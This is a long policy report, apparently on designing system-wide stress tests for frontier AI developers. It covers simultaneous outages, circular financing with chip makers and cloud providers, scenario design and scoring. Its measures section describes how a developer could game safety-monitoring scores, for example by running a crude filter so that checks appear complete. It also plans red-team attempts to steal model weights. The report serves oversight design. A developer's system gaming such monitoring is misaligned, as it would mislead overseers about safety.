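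Most of those incidents were probably smaller than the one on 3 September, which affected 15 components of ChatGPT and four of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. If only one in five was as broad, the chance of an overlap with any single outage at a rival falls to between 2% and 4%. If rivals had 20 outages of this length in a year, the chance of at least one such overlap would be between about a third and a little over a half. People noticed the 3 September outages because they overlapped, and nobody wrote about the days without an overlap.

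OpenAI's incidents also had varied causes. Supplier or cloud maintenance disrupted its services three times in July, on the 19th, 21st and 23rd. On another occasion, OpenAI broke its own login system with a routing change that did not match the software already running. One company's problem can also have several causes at once. When Claude gave poorer answers for several weeks in 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs, in a post-mortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*.

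The most likely explanation for the failures on 3 September is that the Memphis outage stopped Grok and probably much of Claude, while ChatGPT had a separate routing fault. Users switching from Grok and Claude may have made ChatGPT's recovery harder. OpenAI has marked its incident record "Write-up published", and its engineers' findings should take precedence over anything inferred from the timing of the outages.

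### Outages with a known cause

Tauschek describes the causes of three large outages in 2025 that reached AI services. OpenAI's write-up of 23 July 2026 adds a fourth.

| Outage | Cause | How long it lasted | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy update with blank fields triggered a software defect worldwide | About 3 hours at Google; 2 hours 28 minutes at Cloudflare | Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models |
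| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | A fault in an automated system left a database without a working internet address | More than 14 hours | ChatGPT |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic | Just over 3 hours for the main impact; almost 6 to full recovery | ChatGPT and Claude |
| OpenAI's infrastructure provider, July 2026 | Network maintenance reached more equipment than intended | 6 hours 42 minutes, in two waves | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers |

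The durations for 2025 are the suppliers' own. An AI service could have recovered sooner or later than its supplier.

In October 2025, Snapchat, Slack and other companies with no connection to AI had trouble at the same time as ChatGPT, so outsiders could see at once that something they all relied on had failed. No such wider damage appeared on 3 September, which is evidence against a failure at a big cloud provider. It is weak evidence against a failure at Memphis, because SpaceX rents its chips there to only a few AI companies and the site could fail without anyone else noticing.

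In June 2025 Cloudflare lost services because it stored data with a supplier whose storage failed during the Google outage. A customer who had bought from both Google and Cloudflare to be safe could have lost both. This is the hidden-supplier problem from the mapping exercise, and it became obvious only when the supplier failed.

The July 2026 outage included a second-round effect inside a single supplier. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI needed. Engineers had to get those defences lifted as well as repair the original fault.

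### What to record before the next failure

To learn from the next joint outage, a designer needs the companies to start collecting the right data before it happens. Traffic data is the most important. Each developer should keep a record of its requests per minute, counting retries, existing customers and new arrivals separately, along with the normal level for that hour and weekday. Without the normal level, nobody can distinguish a surge of displaced users from ordinary traffic.

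Start times should come from the first failed requests, not the first public notice. Users were reporting trouble with Grok from about 13:00, half an hour before the official start of the failure, according to Android Authority's *Is Grok not working for you?* (2026). A 30-minute error could reverse the apparent order of two failures and make a possible cause look like a possible effect. Tauschek advises businesses to regularly send their own test requests to the models they use, and a supervisor could do the same for every developer, using a single clock.

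Each developer also needs a dated record of which models run at which site and how much spare capacity it has elsewhere. With that record, Anthropic could have shown within minutes whether the failing Claude models were the ones running in Memphis. A list compiled afterwards is less reliable, because engineers move work between sites during an outage. The developer should keep the record somewhere that does not depend on the suppliers it describes. When Amazon's storage service failed in 2017, Amazon could not use the console for updating its status page, because the console relied on the same storage.

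Knowing which supplier failed matters as much as knowing what went wrong. OpenAI's account of 23 July is a good model in most respects, with times, a mechanism and a list of repairs, but it does not name the provider. Microsoft published a report of an incident in its West US region on the same date, so Azure is a plausible candidate. Without the name, outsiders cannot check whether another developer had trouble that day for the same reason. Companies that did not want to publish the name could give it to a supervisor in confidence.

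Stress-test designers cannot yet rely on public incident registers to estimate how often developers fail together. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini with the other three and describes the disruptions as confirmed by the companies, although Google had confirmed nothing. A designer who used that entry would count four confirmed failures instead of three and treat them as one event when they may have been two.

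## Mapping the financing that ties developers and suppliers together

The outages of 3 September 2026 lasted a few hours. A loss of funding would take months to spread, and it could reach developers that share no chips or buildings, because they raise money from the same lenders and investors.

Developers promise to buy years of compute, suppliers borrow against those promises, and some suppliers also invest in the developers. Wee (2026), in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, owns a data centre and borrows to build it. A large technology company leases the building or commits to buying its capacity, and those payments repay the debt. Much of the borrowing therefore stays off the technology company's balance sheet. Many of these commitments are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays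 whether or not it uses the capacity.

### One forecast behind several balance sheets

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, as Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. That averages $60 billion a year, but OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows very quickly or investors make up the difference.

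OpenAI will need a great deal of outside money even if it meets its sales forecasts. *科技巨头，爆雷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a Financial Times report on a presentation that OpenAI gave in July. OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030, but it also expected its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to total minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

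Oracle counts the contract as part of its $664 billion of committed future revenue. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a severe critique of Oracle's credit rating, estimates that about 45% of that total depends on OpenAI, which matches the size of the contract. Oracle plans to invest up to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year and expects to recover at most $25 billion of that from customers. It already has $135 billion of debt, by Dubitsky's count.

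In late 2025 a group of banks lent about $18 billion to start building Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus in New Mexico that is part of Oracle's work for OpenAI. The banks meant to sell the debt to other investors, but by September 2026 the sale had stalled, and they were quoting prices of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Selling the whole loan at 90 cents would cost them $1.8 billion. A bank that had planned to sell its share and lend again now has less room to finance another data centre, even one for a different developer.

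| Balance sheet | What is on it or promised | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $300 billion of payments to Oracle | Revenue grows about tenfold by 2030, and investors cover the shortfall |
| Oracle | $664 billion of committed revenue, about 45% of it from OpenAI | OpenAI pays |
| Project Jupiter's banks | An $18 billion loan | Oracle's credit holds up, which depends partly on OpenAI |

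Adding these figures together would count much of the same money more than once, because it would pass from OpenAI's customers to OpenAI, then to Oracle and its lenders. But if the first forecast is too high, OpenAI, Oracle and the lenders would all be worse off. If firms estimated their own losses in a stress test, they would all need to use the same forecast for OpenAI. Otherwise, OpenAI might assume a bad year while Oracle assumed that OpenAI would pay in full.

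### When a supplier funds its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier provides money or guarantees to a customer, which then buys from that supplier. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a developer, which spends it on chips. The chip maker reports 10 of sales and the developer reports 10 of new funding, but no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips for shares. The swap is a good investment if people later pay enough to use the developer's models. Otherwise, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and the developer's future orders.

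Nvidia reportedly offered a $250 billion guarantee so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) describes this as Nvidia's third attempt in under a year to restructure its support for OpenAI. The first was a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive later called "never a commitment". A stress test should therefore count only money that an investor is legally bound to provide, and check what would release the investor from that obligation.

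Chip makers also guarantee the future resale value of chips that customers use as security for loans. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report, these guarantees often come with equity investments. The Federal Reserve concluded that the firms giving this support could be much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

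Chip makers are most likely to have to pay out on the guarantees when their own sales are weak. If a chip maker has promised that a chip will be worth 60 in three years and the market price is then 40, it owes 20. Used chips are cheap when demand for computing is weak, and weak demand would probably reduce the chip maker's sales of new chips too.

Supplier finance can soften a shock. A supplier may understand its customer's business better than a bank does, and a cash-rich supplier can support a developer through a shortage that would deter other lenders. But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this funding also makes it hard to tell how much customers would buy with their own money. A stress test could estimate how many orders would remain if suppliers stopped funding their customers.

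### The Bank of England's November assessment

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the figure combines debt they have already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

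The total is not an estimate of losses, because a company that pays rent gets the use of a building in return, and most guarantees may never cost anything. Estimating losses would require a scenario, the chance that each guarantee would have to be paid, and the amount a company could recover by renting the capacity to someone else. The total may also count some of the same equipment twice. For example, Google has promised to pay SpaceX for chips, and SpaceX borrows to buy chips that it rents out.

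OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The $4 trillion reflects their purchase commitments only indirectly, through what the hyperscalers have borrowed or promised in order to serve them. Anyone running a stress test of developers would therefore have to collect these commitments separately.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a similar count by the Federal Reserve found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of resale value. These totals exclude debt, which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expected to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The two central banks' totals are close but cover different companies, as the Federal Reserve includes Nvidia and Broadcom and leaves out SpaceX. The Federal Reserve cautions that its $3 trillion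 is not directly comparable with debt because it adds up future payments without discounting them, so a dollar due in ten years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that if chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the sector is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027 and to be met from more sources, including private credit and loans to heavily indebted companies.

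The Bank of England calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It says stress could spread in two ways. Lower expectations of AI revenue could make the commitments harder to finance or meet, and investors who lose heavily on AI shares might sell government bonds and other assets to reduce their borrowing. Such selling would be a fire sale in markets unrelated to AI. Opacity could make both problems worse, since investors who cannot tell who will bear the losses may sell everything that looks similar.

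Life insurers, private lenders and funds that buy low-rated bonds hold most of the riskier debt, according to the Federal Reserve. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. Much of that lending would be sound even if an AI developer failed, because a utility or a company like Microsoft has plenty of other income. The ECB considers euro-area banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices immaterial but warns that losses could reach the banks through funds and other non-banks.

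These routes are plausible, but the Bank of England has not calculated how much they would add to an initial loss, so a stress test of developers would have to.

### How a funding shock could reach other developers

Suppose one large developer earns much less than it expected. The shock could then reach its rivals in five steps:

1. The developer misses its revenue forecast. If OpenAI's revenue in 2030 were 20% below its forecast, it would be $70 billion short in one year, more than its average annual bill from Oracle.
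2. It cuts or renegotiates purchases. It can leave contracts with short notice periods first, such as the 90 days in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX. A take-or-pay contract protects the supplier for longer, but only while the developer has money to pay.
3. The supplier's credit weakens. Lenders charge it more, and a rating agency may downgrade it. Funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds may then have to sell.
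4. The supplier delays or cancels unfinished capacity and tries to resell what is already running.
5. Other developers find that compute has become cheaper or more expensive.

The third step can come early because, as in DebtRank, lenders can lose money well before anyone defaults. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk. By 12 November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default cost about $300,000 a year, compared with less than $60,000 twelve months before. Reports attribute the pressure mainly to Oracle's growing debt, not to a missed payment by OpenAI.

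An exit clause that protects a developer also passes risk to its supplier. According to Faisal, SpaceX agreed a $32 billion debt deal in November to pay for access to chips. It will have to repay its lenders whether or not tenants such as Anthropic stay. A test of Anthropic alone would count the 90-day exit clause as a strength, while a test that also covered SpaceX would count it as a weakness for SpaceX and model how its lenders would respond.

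Delays can spread from one contract to another. Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes projects that combine loans, insurance policies and payments due at construction milestones, so that one failure can expose several backers to losses. For instance, if a builder misses a milestone because the tenant is renegotiating, the next payment may not arrive, which would lengthen the delay.

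Whether other developers gain or lose depends mainly on when we look. In the first few months, a supplier with empty data centres may cut its prices, and a rival short of compute can rent them if its software runs on those chips. But cancelled projects reduce supply later. Since Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, its rivals might benefit for several months and then find too little new capacity in the following year, a shortage that a test covering only three months could miss.

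Lenders may also start to charge every AI company more. The Bank of England has already seen lower-rated AI borrowers pay higher rates relative to safe debt. Bonds of CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, yielding around 18%. A developer with good sales could then lose a planned data centre because its supplier cannot borrow at a rate the rent would cover.

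### Reasons to expect a smaller shock

So far these links have transmitted little stress. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices later partly recovered. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing made some of the falls worse, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets and judged the UK financial system resilient. This is evidence that a sharp fall in technology shares need not cause a wider crisis, but it is weaker evidence about a missed revenue forecast, which would also reduce the payments that support the debt.

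The largest hyperscalers also have strong earnings from advertising, software and ordinary cloud customers. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found that their cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. Amazon or Google could probably lose a large AI customer and keep building. Oracle and CoreWeave are less able to absorb such a loss, so a test should not treat all suppliers as equally safe.

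A data centre is still usable after its owner defaults. Lenders may take a large loss, but a new owner that paid less for the building can charge lower rent and still make a profit. So a financial failure can leave developers with cheaper compute, whereas a fire destroys the capacity. This is the strongest reason to expect second-round effects to be small or even helpful.

When a data centre changes hands, the new owner can rent it to someone else, so the change does not help a developer that has run out of money. An unfinished site cannot serve anyone until somebody pays to complete it. The Bank of England warned in July that data centres may become outdated sooner than expected if they cannot support newer chips.

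### Who decides whether a service continues

Wee compares two infrastructure companies that failed without an abrupt shutdown. One of them, UKCloud, served British public bodies and went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023 UKCloud's services had closed and its customers had moved, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services.

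Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to fund operations, subject to the court's approval, and Cyxtera reported that its platform kept running normally. By contrast, the lender to Builder.ai, a software company, seized most of the company's cash in 2025, and Builder.ai entered insolvency proceedings.

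In each case, people outside the service contract had much of the power over whether the service continued. Contracts with lenders often focus on repayment. One special-purpose vehicle issued $27.3 billion of debt for a Louisiana data centre that Meta will lease. If the leases end and the property's value falls far enough, Meta must make a payment, up to a fixed limit. Wee observes that these terms protect investors but do not establish whether a service running at the data centre could continue or move.

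Wee calls the shortfall in such a crisis the "continuity-funding gap". It can be written as

gap = cost of keeping, moving or safely closing the service − money legally available in time.

If a service needs 30 and its administrators can spend 10, the gap is 20. Filling that gap after two weeks is little help to a hospital that can manage without the service for only two days.

A frontier developer would need far more money than Cyxtera did. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, or at most about $16 million a day. $200 million would therefore have paid for at least 12 days of that computing, but not for staff or research. Customers would cover part of the cost while they stayed. But businesses that feared a shutdown might leave early, as depositors leave a weak bank, and each departure would increase the shortfall.

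Hyperscalers that have invested in a developer might rescue it to protect their shares and the income from their data centres, or they might prefer to take over its customers for their own models. Testers who examined the developer alone would have to assume one or the other, but in a joint test they could ask the hyperscalers in advance what they would do.

Users have some legal protection. The EU Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and EU financial rules require banks and other financial firms to have tested exit plans. But Wee warns that exporting data from a proprietary AI service may not preserve what the model did. A bank that uses Claude to detect fraud could take its records elsewhere, but it would have to test another model before relying on it.

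Safety work may be harder to protect than the service, because customers pay for answers and seldom pay directly for research into whether the next model is dangerous. An administrator trying to repay creditors could keep the profitable service open and cut that research first. Some of the research could wait if the developer had also stopped training new models, but work that protects people from the existing models would have to continue, including monitoring for misuse, fixing security flaws and guarding the weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model. The weights would also be among the assets creditors most wanted to sell, and the highest bidder might not be able to keep them secure.

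## Writing the scenarios and choosing what to measure

A map of suppliers and lenders shows where a shock could spread, but the damage depends on how developers and suppliers react. The designer of a stress test has to find out what these firms would do, choose shocks severe enough to make them act, and decide which kinds of harm to count.

### Who should do the calculating

In their report to the G7, Banque de France and the Bank of England describe three ways to divide the work. In a top-down test, the authorities run their own model and don't need to ask firms anything. In a bottom-up test, firms work out how they would respond and submit their projections. A hybrid test combines the two.

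A top-down test is quick to repeat, but the authorities have to guess how firms would react. They usually apply average rules to every firm, which understates the overreactions that cause much of the amplification in a real crisis.

Many of these models also leave out the buyer. When a bank sells bonds, a formula lowers the price, but no institution has to find the money to buy them. This assumes that the market outside the model is always large enough to absorb the sales, which may be reasonable in a test of one sector but less so in a test of the whole system. In a model of AI developers, the same shortcut would let every developer that lost its chips rent replacements from somebody outside the model.

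Firms can supply details that the authorities lack. In the 2023–24 British exercise, asset managers explained that withdrawals from their funds depended on the funds' performance, rebalancing and investors' need for cash, and the Bank of England has since put all three into its models. But firms' projections take a long time to prepare and check, and they are incomplete if important firms decline to take part or are outside the authorities' reach.

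The French exercise is a hybrid in which the authorities used a model to set the size of the shock, then asked firms for their plans. They can use the model again to estimate how the planned sales would move prices and what everyone outside the sample would do.

A hybrid would suit AI developers best. There are few enough of them for a designer to question each one, and an average would be of little use. For example, only Google can explain whether it would rent out its spare chips in a shortage. The designer also needs a central model to check developers' plans against each supplier's spare capacity, so suppliers have to take part too.

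Google and SpaceX are each both a supplier and a developer. The Banque de France and the Bank of England call the modelling of conglomerates a blind spot of system-wide tests, and it would be a serious one here. The designer should ask Google's cloud business and its AI lab for separate answers, then check that the cloud business hasn't promised customers the same chips that the lab expects to use.

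Contracts change quickly, so after the first full exercise the designer could add new ones to the model every quarter and ask for new plans once a year. A cheaper way to begin is a desktop exercise, in which the authorities do the analysis and firms comment on it.

Publishing only aggregate results protects firms less when there are so few of them. If two developers rent from the same site and the designer publishes their combined loss, each can subtract its own figure to find its rival's. The designer may have to publish a range or describe a weakness without giving a number.

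### Cyber stress tests and impact tolerances

The Bank of England also runs stress tests of operational failures, which are a closer model for AI developers than a capital test. Two of its directors write in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) that capital "does not mitigate the impacts of operational disruption". These tests instead use an impact tolerance, which the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) defines as the maximum tolerable level of disruption.

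In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set an impact tolerance for payments. Under it, the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible scenario. An impact tolerance suits AI services because it applies to the service that users receive, whatever caused the failure.

The 2022 test covered retail payments. It followed a 2019 pilot, and FStech's *UK banks to face tougher BoE 'cyber stress test'* reports that the Committee widened the new test to include second-round effects. In the scenario described in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023), an attacker with help from an insider changes payees' details at two firms at once, and staff discover it outside business hours. The Bank assumed that the attack had succeeded and did not examine whether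 firms could have prevented it. Firms worked through their responses on paper, and the test had no pass mark.

Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to check how much capacity their fallback systems had, and to write playbooks so that each would know how the others were likely to act. They also recommended preparing ways to help customers until payments were working again, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

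The test led the Committee to revise the tolerance. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2023), meeting the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, for instance if a bank rushed out payments using corrupted records. A firm might also be unable to restore its service until a third party recovered. The Committee now expects firms to prepare for such cases and limit the harm until the service returns.

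The scenario in the 2024 test was an attack on the data that financial firms use to settle trades. Firms worked through three versions of the attack: suspected, confirmed and prolonged. Some chose to process no transactions because they thought partial records would be harder to sort out later, or because they believed the rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting the most important payments first. The Financial Conduct Authority, which wrote those rules, replied that processing payments rigidly in order was more likely to break them. An AI developer might be similarly unsure whether it could serve a hospital before a paying customer who had asked first.

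Service providers in the 2024 test could lend to customers whose trades had not settled, but didn't know how much those customers would need in a long outage. Firms also found it hard to decide whether to disconnect from an infected system, because disconnecting could stop the attack from spreading but also rule out workarounds that needed the connection. If they disconnected, getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect could take longer than the impact tolerance allowed.

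These tests are good at exposing mistaken assumptions but have produced little evidence about the size of second-round effects. Neither letter includes an estimate of how much firms' reactions added to the disruption. Setting a tolerance also does not ensure that firms use it. In 2024, most participants still lacked a mature understanding of the tolerance for payments.

The Bank of England has since widened the tests beyond cyberattacks. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2026 scenario in which a cloud provider and other third parties fail, with findings due in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 round will include a scenario involving frontier AI. Both rounds test financial firms, but the Bank also plans to invite organisations it does not regulate as observers and advisers, so an AI developer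 or a hyperscaler could see how the method works before anyone applied it to them.

### How severe to make a scenario, and what to allow

Past outages of frontier AI services are a poor guide to how severe a scenario should be, because the services are only a few years old and their large outages have usually lasted hours. The Basel Committee accepts scenarios without historical precedent when past data contain no severe crisis. Events in other industries can help keep such scenarios plausible. In September 2025, for example, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down hundreds of public services, and many were still offline two weeks later.

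Mackinnon and Benjamin list ways to make a scenario harsher without rewriting it: lengthening the disruption, starting it at an awkward hour, involving more firms, or assuming that the first backup has failed too. Each version tests whether a developer's plan depends on one favorable circumstance.

Developers should be free to do anything that their contracts and software already allow, but they should not assume that the government will rescue them or that they can rent chips that nobody has. They should give an amount and a time for each response, such as "we would move work that needs 30,000 GPUs to Amazon within six hours", because the designer cannot model "we would use another cloud". The Bank of England showed participants in its first system-wide exercise an example of a completed form, which would help here too.

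In a sudden outage scenario, the designer should withhold the cause at first, following the French example. But in a funding scenario, lenders need to know the cause, because they would respond differently to weak sales than to an accounting scandal.

### Five scenarios

| Shock | First-round effect | Responses allowed | Likely second-round channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large compute site or cloud region stops for two weeks | Its tenants lose capacity for service and research | Move work, pause research, ration customers, rent idle chips | Developers claim the same idle chips; users move to rivals |
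| No new AI chips arrive for a year | Planned capacity fails to appear | Raise prices, limit usage, keep old chips, take chips from research | Suppliers that also build models keep scarce chips; rents rise |
| One developer can raise no new money for a year | Its cash runs down | Cut research, leave short contracts, renegotiate, seek a buyer | Its suppliers' lenders withdraw from other projects |
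| Several developers find malicious code or data from a supplier they share | Each has to stop or run systems it can't trust | Disconnect, return to an older version, inspect, rebuild | Users move to services that may stop next; developers compete for investigators |
| One developer's newest models stop everywhere for 30 days | All their users lose them, although the chips still work | Offer older models, refer users to rivals, release idle chips | Users overload rivals, which may cut safety checks to keep up |

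**A compute site or cloud region is lost.** A two-week outage is long enough for a pause in research to become damaging and for customers to sign up with a rival. The site could be one that only AI companies use, like SpaceX's in Memphis, or an ordinary cloud region. If an ordinary region failed, shops, banks and hospitals would also look for spare capacity, and the designer has to estimate how much they would take.

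A 24-hour outage of Amazon's cloud region in Dublin would cost UK businesses about £1 billion in direct revenue, according to an estimate reported in CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*. For the Northern Virginia region, the figure is about £650 million. Both figures leave out wider supply-chain losses, so they are closer to first-round estimates. Multiplying them by 14 would not give the cost of a two-week outage, because some businesses would find workarounds and some customers would only postpone their purchases, while other customers would leave for good.

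**Chip deliveries stop for a year.** The hardware shortage in the Bank of England's private-markets exercise is a precedent for this scenario. Developers would feel the shortage at different times. If a developer uses a share u of its capacity today and its usage grows at a rate g each month, it runs out after

ln(1 ÷ u) ÷ ln(1 + g) months.

If usage grows 5% a month, a developer using 75% of its capacity reaches the limit in about six months, and one using 95% reaches it in about one. The second developer would start bidding for idle chips long before the first, and might take the ones the first was counting on. More efficient software could delay the shortage for both. The scenario should run for two years, because chip makers would still have a backlog when deliveries resumed.

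**One developer loses its funding.** The loss could spread through its suppliers and their lenders. The designer should run this scenario for each developer in turn, because developers rely on different lenders and the results would differ. Also, if the designer picked only one developer and the choice leaked, investors might take it as an official forecast that the developer would fail.

**A common software or data supplier is compromised.** UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns that either a compromise at a common provider or a precautionary shutdown could disrupt several firms at once. The designer could include both a suspected and a confirmed compromise, as the 2024 cyber test did, since a developer might keep running after a rumour but stop once it had proof. The scenario could also begin without an attacker. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney,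 Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) cites the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike.

Bad training data would cause problems more slowly. A developer that discovered the bad data months later might have to retrain a model, and others that had bought the same data would need large amounts of compute to retrain theirs at the same time.

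**One developer's models are halted.** A government might order the halt, or the developer might stop the models itself after finding that one was dangerous. The Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Copies of the model on other clouds would not help, because the developer would have to stop those too. But its chips would be idle, and rivals could use them to serve the displaced users if contracts and software allowed it. The second-round effects could therefore be much milder than after a fire.

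A developer or government may hesitate to stop a dangerous model if it expects a halt to disrupt hospitals and overload every rival. The scenario would show whether that fear is justified and which users need a backup to make a halt easier to order.

### Four measures and how to game them

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the CET1 ratio, and once a result matters, they will have a reason to make it look good.

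The measure closest to an impact tolerance is hours of service to critical users, meaning those who would cause or suffer serious harm without it. For each group of users,

harm = max(0, D − T),

where D is how many hours the service is down and T is how many hours the group can manage without it. If an emergency dispatcher can manage for one hour, a 14-hour outage causes 13 hours of harm. A law firm that can manage for a day suffers none.

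The users should set T, because a developer would be tempted to overstate it. A developer could also improve its score by labeling very few customers as critical, or by answering with a much weaker model and counting that as normal service. Testers can send their own questions and set a minimum quality for the answers. A harder problem is that the developer may not know who its critical users are. A hospital may buy software that another company built on the developer's model, and neither may tell the developer that patients depend on it.

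Developers also check requests and answers for misuse, so the designer could measure the share that still gets checked. Suppose a developer can check 100 requests a second and normally receives 100. A rival fails, and traffic rises to 130. If the developer answers every request, it checks only 77% of them, even though it has lost no chips or suppliers. A test of this developer alone would not show that drop, so monitoring is an especially useful measure of second-round harm to safety.

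The developer could report 100% by running a crude filter over the other 30 requests. Testers can catch this by mixing known harmful requests into the traffic and counting how many the developer detects. The developer could also get back to 100% by turning away 30 users, which would be a sensible way to keep the service safe but would reduce its hours of service.

The security of model weights has no natural unit of measurement. A simulated attack is better evidence than a questionnaire, which would record only what the developer believed about itself. In the CBEST programme, described in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, an accredited company tries to get through a financial firm's defences using methods based on current threats. Testers could do the same to an AI developer and record how far they got and how long staff took to notice.

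Testers should try to steal the model's weights while the developer is rehearsing an emergency move to another cloud, because each new copy gives a thief another place to steal them from. A developer could make its security look better than it is by limiting the test to its best-defended site or telling staff the date in advance. Stopping the attack in a fair test would still not prove that the developer could stop the next one.

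Months of cash are easier to calculate:

months = (cash + money that others are legally bound to provide) ÷ net monthly spending.

A developer with 30 units of cash and committed funding that spends 2.5 a month more than it receives can last 12 months. If customers leave and suppliers demand payment in advance, net spending might double, and the money would last six months. The developer could make this figure look better by delaying bills until after the test, counting free cloud credits as cash, or assuming deep, unplanned research cuts. The test designer can limit this by choosing the measurement date afterwards and applying the same accounting rules to every developer. Cash matters much more when funding stops than in a two-week outage.

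Averaging the four measures into one score would let a rich developer make up for poor monitoring with cash. A better headline figure would be the number of hours a developer serves critical users while keeping safety monitoring above a minimum and the weights at sites that have passed a security test. A developer could not then improve its result by switching off its safety checks. Months of cash could be a separate result for the longer scenarios.

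The scoring needs an exception for deliberate halts. If the designer counted every lost hour against the developer, the developer would have a reason to keep a dangerous model running. The Bank of England met a similar problem when it found that restoring payments on time could do more harm than good. The designer could record the hours lost to a deliberate halt but judge the developer on how well it had prepared its critical users for one.

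### Working back from the failure

Each of the five scenarios starts with a shock that somebody has thought of. A reverse stress test, like the one the ECB ran in 2026, starts with the failure instead. This also makes it harder for firms to choose gentle scenarios, which *Basel releases stress-testing guidance* reports as one criticism of banks.

British banks have to test their business plans to the point of failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Reverse stress testing* defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and it can no longer do business, such as when most of its counterparties refuse to deal with it. This may happen well before the firm runs out of money. A developer with nine months of cash could fail in the same way if its largest customers left and its cloud suppliers would not renew their contracts.

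In a joint test, all developers need to start from the same failure, such as "hospitals lose both of the AI services they rely on for 24 hours". The designer then searches for the fewest supplier losses that would produce it. Suppose each service runs on three clouds and needs two of them to serve its critical users. It would take at least two cloud failures to interrupt either service, but if both use the same login provider, that company's failure alone could interrupt both.

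With 40 suppliers on the map, there are 40 single losses, 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three to consider. A computer can check them all quickly, but developers cannot write a plan for each. The designer can use the central model to find the worst few, then ask developers how they would respond.

This search doesn't estimate how likely any combination is, and it can't find a supplier missing from the map. Some combinations would require so many unrelated accidents that they aren't worth preparing for, so engineers should look for events that could cause the losses together, such as a flood or a faulty update. The designer should also keep the results secret, because a list of the fewest suppliers whose failure would stop several AI services would be very useful to an attacker.

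## Calculating the second round: a worked example

A designer can calculate a second-round effect with simple arithmetic. This invented example uses the scenario in which a compute site fails. Three developers, A, B and C, together receive 300 requests a minute. A runs half its capacity on chips rented from supplier X and half on its own chips. B rents half its capacity from X and half from supplier Y, and C rents all of its capacity from Y. Then X fails completely.

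| Developer | Demand | Capacity before | Capacity after | Requests turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 (60 from X, 60 its own) | 60 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 90 (45 from X, 45 from Y) | 45 | 35 |
| C | 120 | 140 (all from Y) | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 350 | 245 | 75 |

In the first round, A and B turn away 75 requests a minute, a quarter of the total. C does not use X, so it passes its own test with capacity to spare.

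### When users move to C

Suppose 60% of the requests that A and B turn away move to C, while the other senders wait or give up. This demand spillover adds 45 requests a minute, so C's load rises from 120 to 165.

If C turns away the 25 requests it cannot serve and answers the other 140, total unmet demand is 30 + 25 = 55. The second round reduces the harm from 75 to 55 because users move to C's idle capacity. No other movement of users could reduce it further, because the three developers can now serve only 245 of the 300 requests.

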